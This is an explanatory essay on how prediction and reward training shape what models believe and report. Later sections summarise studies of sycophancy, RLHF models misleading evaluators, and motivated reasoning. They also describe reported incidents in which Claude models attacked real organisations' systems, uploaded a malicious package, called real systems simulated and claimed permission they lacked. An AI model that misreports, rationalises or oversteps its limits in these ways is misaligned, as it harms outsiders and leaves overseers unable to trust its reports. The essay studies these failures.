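What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how it is moving, but too few to trace its orbit.

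The network with the longer memory predicted more accurately, so selection for prediction would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's. Kepler's description is true of these orbits, so the network did not learn a useful fiction, but it lacks the information needed to answer other questions about gravity. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would handle unfamiliar systems better.

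### Broader training, network size and explicit prediction

Beckmann and colleagues also compared five taxi networks. In their detour test, they replaced the network's choice three times out of four with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, as long as the destination could still be reached.

| Training | Intersections identified | Streets identified | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
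| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest routes, wide network | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, wide network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, narrow network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, narrow network, extra prediction task | 99.9% | 94.8% | 78.5% |

Broader training had by far the largest effect. The two wide networks had the same design, but the researchers found a detailed map only in the one trained on random walks. That network also saw about three times as many routes, so variety may not explain the whole difference. The two networks trained on shortest routes had an internal compass that pointed towards the destination, but the conclusion that they lack a reliable map still holds.

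The narrow network handled detours better than the wide one because it lost track of its position about a third as often. By most measures, though, its map was no more accurate.

The extra prediction task, from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), requires a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Streets determine where each turn leads, so the task directly encourages the network to represent them. The proportion of streets that researchers could identify rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success with detours rose by only one percentage point.

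All five networks learned by predicting recorded routes, and none pursued a reward, so their results do not show that explicit prediction would correct the CoinRun agent. Learning to predict every frame of the game could give that agent an accurate model of coins, walls and enemies. But if the coin were always beside the end wall, the reward would still not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall, and a more skilful agent would only reach the wall more reliably. Designers who notice this ambiguity can address it directly by moving the coin in some training levels.

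## Language models trained on approval and success

Developers usually train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first to predict text and then to earn reward, based on people's ratings or on whether it completes tasks. The first stage resembles the training of the taxi networks, and the second resembles that of the CoinRun agent. A model can therefore gain accurate information in the first stage and a habit of misreporting it in the second.

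### Predicting text and earning approval

In the first stage of training, the model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it gave probability p to the piece that comes next, its penalty is −ln p. Accurate probabilities therefore bring the lowest average penalty, just as they made the wealth of Kelly's gambler grow fastest. If 60% of the texts that answer some question give answer A and 40% give answer B, the model's average penalty is lowest when it gives A a probability of 60% and B a probability of 40%.

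The same probabilities are best whichever answer is true, because the model is predicting what people write. If answer A is a popular myth and medical textbooks give answer B, the model can predict even more accurately by learning which writers give which answer. Predicting text well therefore takes a good deal of information about the world, but a model that has this information will still repeat the myth when the context resembles text by writers who give it.

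Text prediction also favours calibration, meaning that statements the model gives a 70% probability turn up about 70% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a model gave too much probability overall to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its penalty. Training therefore tends to remove the excess.

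A calibrated model can still write falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that models that predict text well should do so even under ideal conditions. Birthdays are an example because nothing about a name reveals the date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once matters because it indicates how many birthdays are missing from the text. The model need not have false beliefs about the missing birthdays. It could correctly assign equal probability to all 365 dates and still write one that is almost certainly wrong.

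The second stage often uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, another model learns to predict their judgments, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher predicted ratings. Developers also use automatic scores, such as whether a program passes its tests. This training favours true answers only as far as the raters or tests can distinguish them from false ones.

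### Telling a model's belief from its report

A probe like the one for the Othello network can show that a model's internal activity contains some information, but not that the model uses it. A probe that detects one kind of falsehood can also miss another. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a probing method that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The method did little better than chance on programs from a model trained on simulated human judgments.

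Another method is to ask the same question in several formats. If a model gives different answers in conversation and in a multiple-choice test, at least one answer misreports its belief, but the difference doesn't show which. Consistent answers aren't conclusive either, because a model could repeat the same false report in every format. The wording of a question can also change the answer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) found that a model often responded differently to "What's going on?" and to a direct question about whether it was connected to the real internet.

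Researchers can also watch what a model does when something is at stake, or change the evidence and see whether its actions change. But as with Paul and the tiger, they can't tell from the action alone what the model believes. A model that continues a harmful task after seeing signs that the harm is real may doubt the signs or may not care about the harm.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage language models from saying they don't know an answer, such as someone's birthday. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and none if it abstains, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

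Now suppose that a wrong answer loses c points. Answering is then worth p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the test should therefore set the penalty at

c = t/(1 − t).

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

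Two models with identical beliefs take a test of 100 questions. Each is certain of 60 answers, all of them correct, and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One always answers, so it gets 72 right and 28 wrong on average. The other abstains when it is unsure.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of the model that always answers | Score of the model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
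| 0 | 72 | 60 |
| 1 | 44 | 60 |
| 3 | −12 | 60 |

The penalty changes which report of the same belief scores higher, but it gives neither model any information about the 40 hard questions. Similarly, the harm a predator can do affects when an animal should run, but not how likely it is that a predator is there.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some credit, but perhaps less than for a fair answer that contains errors. They propose that test instructions state how confident a model should be before it answers, so that the model can adjust its answers accordingly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of tests and adds that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Kalai and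 colleagues' argument about incentives explains why developers who compete on these tests would produce models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing the tests cause.

### What models know about their own success

A model can follow a confidence threshold only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could do this fairly well on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, though these predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task. In 2025 Casey Barkan and colleagues asked newer models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would succeed at. On tasks with many steps, several became more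 overconfident as they went along.

Reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterwards. GPT-4 may not have lost knowledge, because the training also changes what its probabilities represent. The probability a model gives to each answer letter is at first a forecast of text, but during reinforcement learning it also becomes the probability of an action that can earn reward. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. A model that always chooses A is right 60% of the time, while one that chooses A and B in those proportions is right only 52% of the time. Reward therefore pushes the probability of choosing A towards 100%, even though the evidence for A hasn't changed.

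A different reward can make a model score best when it states its actual chance of being right. Suppose a model gives its confidence in an answer as a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the square of the difference between that number and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). A model that is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.4 if it claims certainty, but 0.24 if it states 0.6, which is the lowest average possible. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues added a penalty of this kind to the usual reward for correct answers, which substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

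### Ratings that reward agreement and persuasion

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to seek approval through agreement, in five AI assistants. When the researchers questioned an assistant's answer and asked whether it was sure, one model, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. They also found that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer the one that matched their own views, so training on such comparisons can reward agreement.

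A model could have an honest reason to give way, since an objection is some evidence of a mistake. But if it was 90% sure of its answer, and users are twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, it should still be about 82% sure after an objection. A model that gives way almost every time is probably changing its stated answer far more than the evidence justifies, although this test didn't measure its belief separately.

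Wen and colleagues studied whether training on ratings also rewards convincing errors. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each program. After reinforcement learning, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although it was correct hardly more often. The table shows how often they accepted incorrect work.

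| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators also expressed high confidence in more of the wrong answers, but their pay for judging programs encouraged them to exaggerate. An evaluator who was 60% sure would earn $5.80 on average by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming to be 75% sure and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the stated confidence as true probabilities.

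Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious faults. They report that the software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model was not given the stories at all. Since neither model usually had enough of the story to identify the right answer, training could reward little except persuasion. When they repaired one of the two story experiments and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, but they did not repeat the study with human evaluators. A milder version of the fault affected about a third of the problems in the programming experiment.

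In the story task, then, the original model usually had no accurate belief to hide. Training made its reports more convincing, but there is no evidence that it changed what the model believed about the stories. The probe may have failed on the programs partly because the model lacked knowledge there too.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the results of *Machine Bullshit* easier to interpret by giving models the relevant facts. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The models advised shoppers about products in 3,600 scenarios. The information they received stated that a product had the feature the customer wanted, stated that it didn't, or left the matter open. The table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed the feature was present, before and after training for customer satisfaction.

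| The model's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues estimated what the models believed by asking them multiple-choice questions and recording the probability of each answer. They then calculated an index that is 0 when a model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. Consistent lying also scores 0, because a liar's claims depend on their beliefs. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

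This is the best evidence among these studies that training on ratings can change what a model says more than what it believes. But the multiple-choice answers are also outputs of the trained model, and training may have changed how well they reflect its beliefs. The model did retain some information about whether the feature was present, since after training it still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when it was present than when it was absent.

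Training also increased the use of true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. These statements did nearly twice as much harm to customers' choices as before training. In a separate test without further training, adding a left- or right-leaning viewpoint to political questions raised the share of misleading half-truths from 0% to 19% in one model. Checking only for false statements would miss such answers.

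### Reasoning towards a trained answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) examines what happens to this reasoning when a model is later given instructions that conflict with the answers its training rewarded. The researchers trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model. One learned to comply with harmful requests. The others learned to recommend either safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or larger delayed rewards. The researchers then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite.

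Over ten rounds of training, the copies increasingly ignored the principles and wrote arguments that their choices followed those principles. One wrote that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to oppose racism. Another model rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose in all five settings. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within one point of the model's.

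The copies trained towards safety and risk defended opposite choices on the same set of problems, much as debaters came to believe whichever side they had to defend. Howe and Carroll separate two questions that such cases raise: whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and whether that reasoning was biased towards a conclusion from the start. A model could sincerely believe its own distorted argument and so honestly report a false belief.

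The experiment doesn't establish whether that happened. Training clearly changed which option the models recommended, but the researchers had no separate measure of whether the models believed the principles allowed that option. A simpler explanation is that a model with a strong habit of recommending one option writes the kind of text that usually comes before that recommendation. In four of the five settings, the main version of the test also asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles, which invites the model to justify an answer it has already given. A stricter version usually produced the same rise, though less steadily. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

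Models don't simply copy this habit from people. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political reasoning on models with no assigned personality, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern.

### Claude models told that they had no internet access

Howe and Carroll, Liang and colleagues, and Wen and colleagues all trained models that are small and old by 2026 standards. A more recent case involves some of the most capable models. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. In each test, a model was asked to find a secret on a target machine and told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

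Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them. The fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident, found that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing their tasks and had acted recklessly.

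The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own. The copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real during the incident.

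This comparison exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies saw the evidence without the earlier instructions, which gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation. They also had to answer a question that the original model ignored 27% of the time. If the instructions justified 99% confidence in a simulation, and each new observation was twice as likely on the real internet, the model would have needed seven independent observations before the real internet became the more likely explanation.

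But the session lasted nearly 1,900 actions, and the model treated realistic details as signs of an elaborate simulation. No observation could count against the idea that it was using a perfect copy of the internet, since the copy would produce the same evidence as the real one. That doesn't make such a copy likely, because few people would build one for a single exercise.

The instructions also don't easily explain why the model's answers changed when the evidence didn't. Researchers paused the record at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when they described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less when the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retreated in this way after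 56% of its admissions that harm was possible, and stopped or limited its actions after only 7% of those admissions.

An attack on outsiders does far more harm than an unfinished exercise, so even an honest estimate of 5% might have been a reason to stop, as a 2% risk was for the animal in the grass.

When the researchers also added more realistic details at one point in the record, the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. When a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued with the original upload, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. Evidence that the target was real therefore affected whether the model went ahead, but only when it left almost no doubt.

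The model's internal activity provides only weak evidence about what it believed. Anthropic used a tool that translates this activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, the tool's output described them as real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The instructions make the original mistake understandable, and the shifting answers suggest that the model's later confidence came partly from motivated reasoning, but neither shows that it secretly knew the truth.

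An unreleased research model gives better evidence that the pressure to finish mattered. After its target shut down, the model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a replica. During this period, it took 31% of the evidence as showing that the internet was real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy of the model. In a later experiment, the researchers let the model abandon an impossible task without penalty, and it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The offer changed the consequences of stopping but not the evidence about the internet.

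This model also admitted at least some bias every time the researchers asked. But the question in Anthropic's published example describes the bias before asking about it, so some of these admissions may have been sycophantic.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which the belief that it was in a simulation can't explain. It said its target was a real company 89% of the time when asked, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none. Further signs that the company was real changed its behaviour little, but a notice forbidding access sharply reduced its attacks.

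Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late in it, so this training did not obviously reward them. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. A model that assumes it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure will rarely be wrong in training, just as the CoinRun agent's strategy of running to the right rarely failed before the coin moved.

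Training that rewards accepting failure can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in 60 simulated runs per model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. A version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning averaged about 5.2, and the released model averaged 4.1. Another version, which had more training on tasks such as those where the right response was to accept failure, averaged 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake.

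Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. In a simulated version of the security test, they took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.
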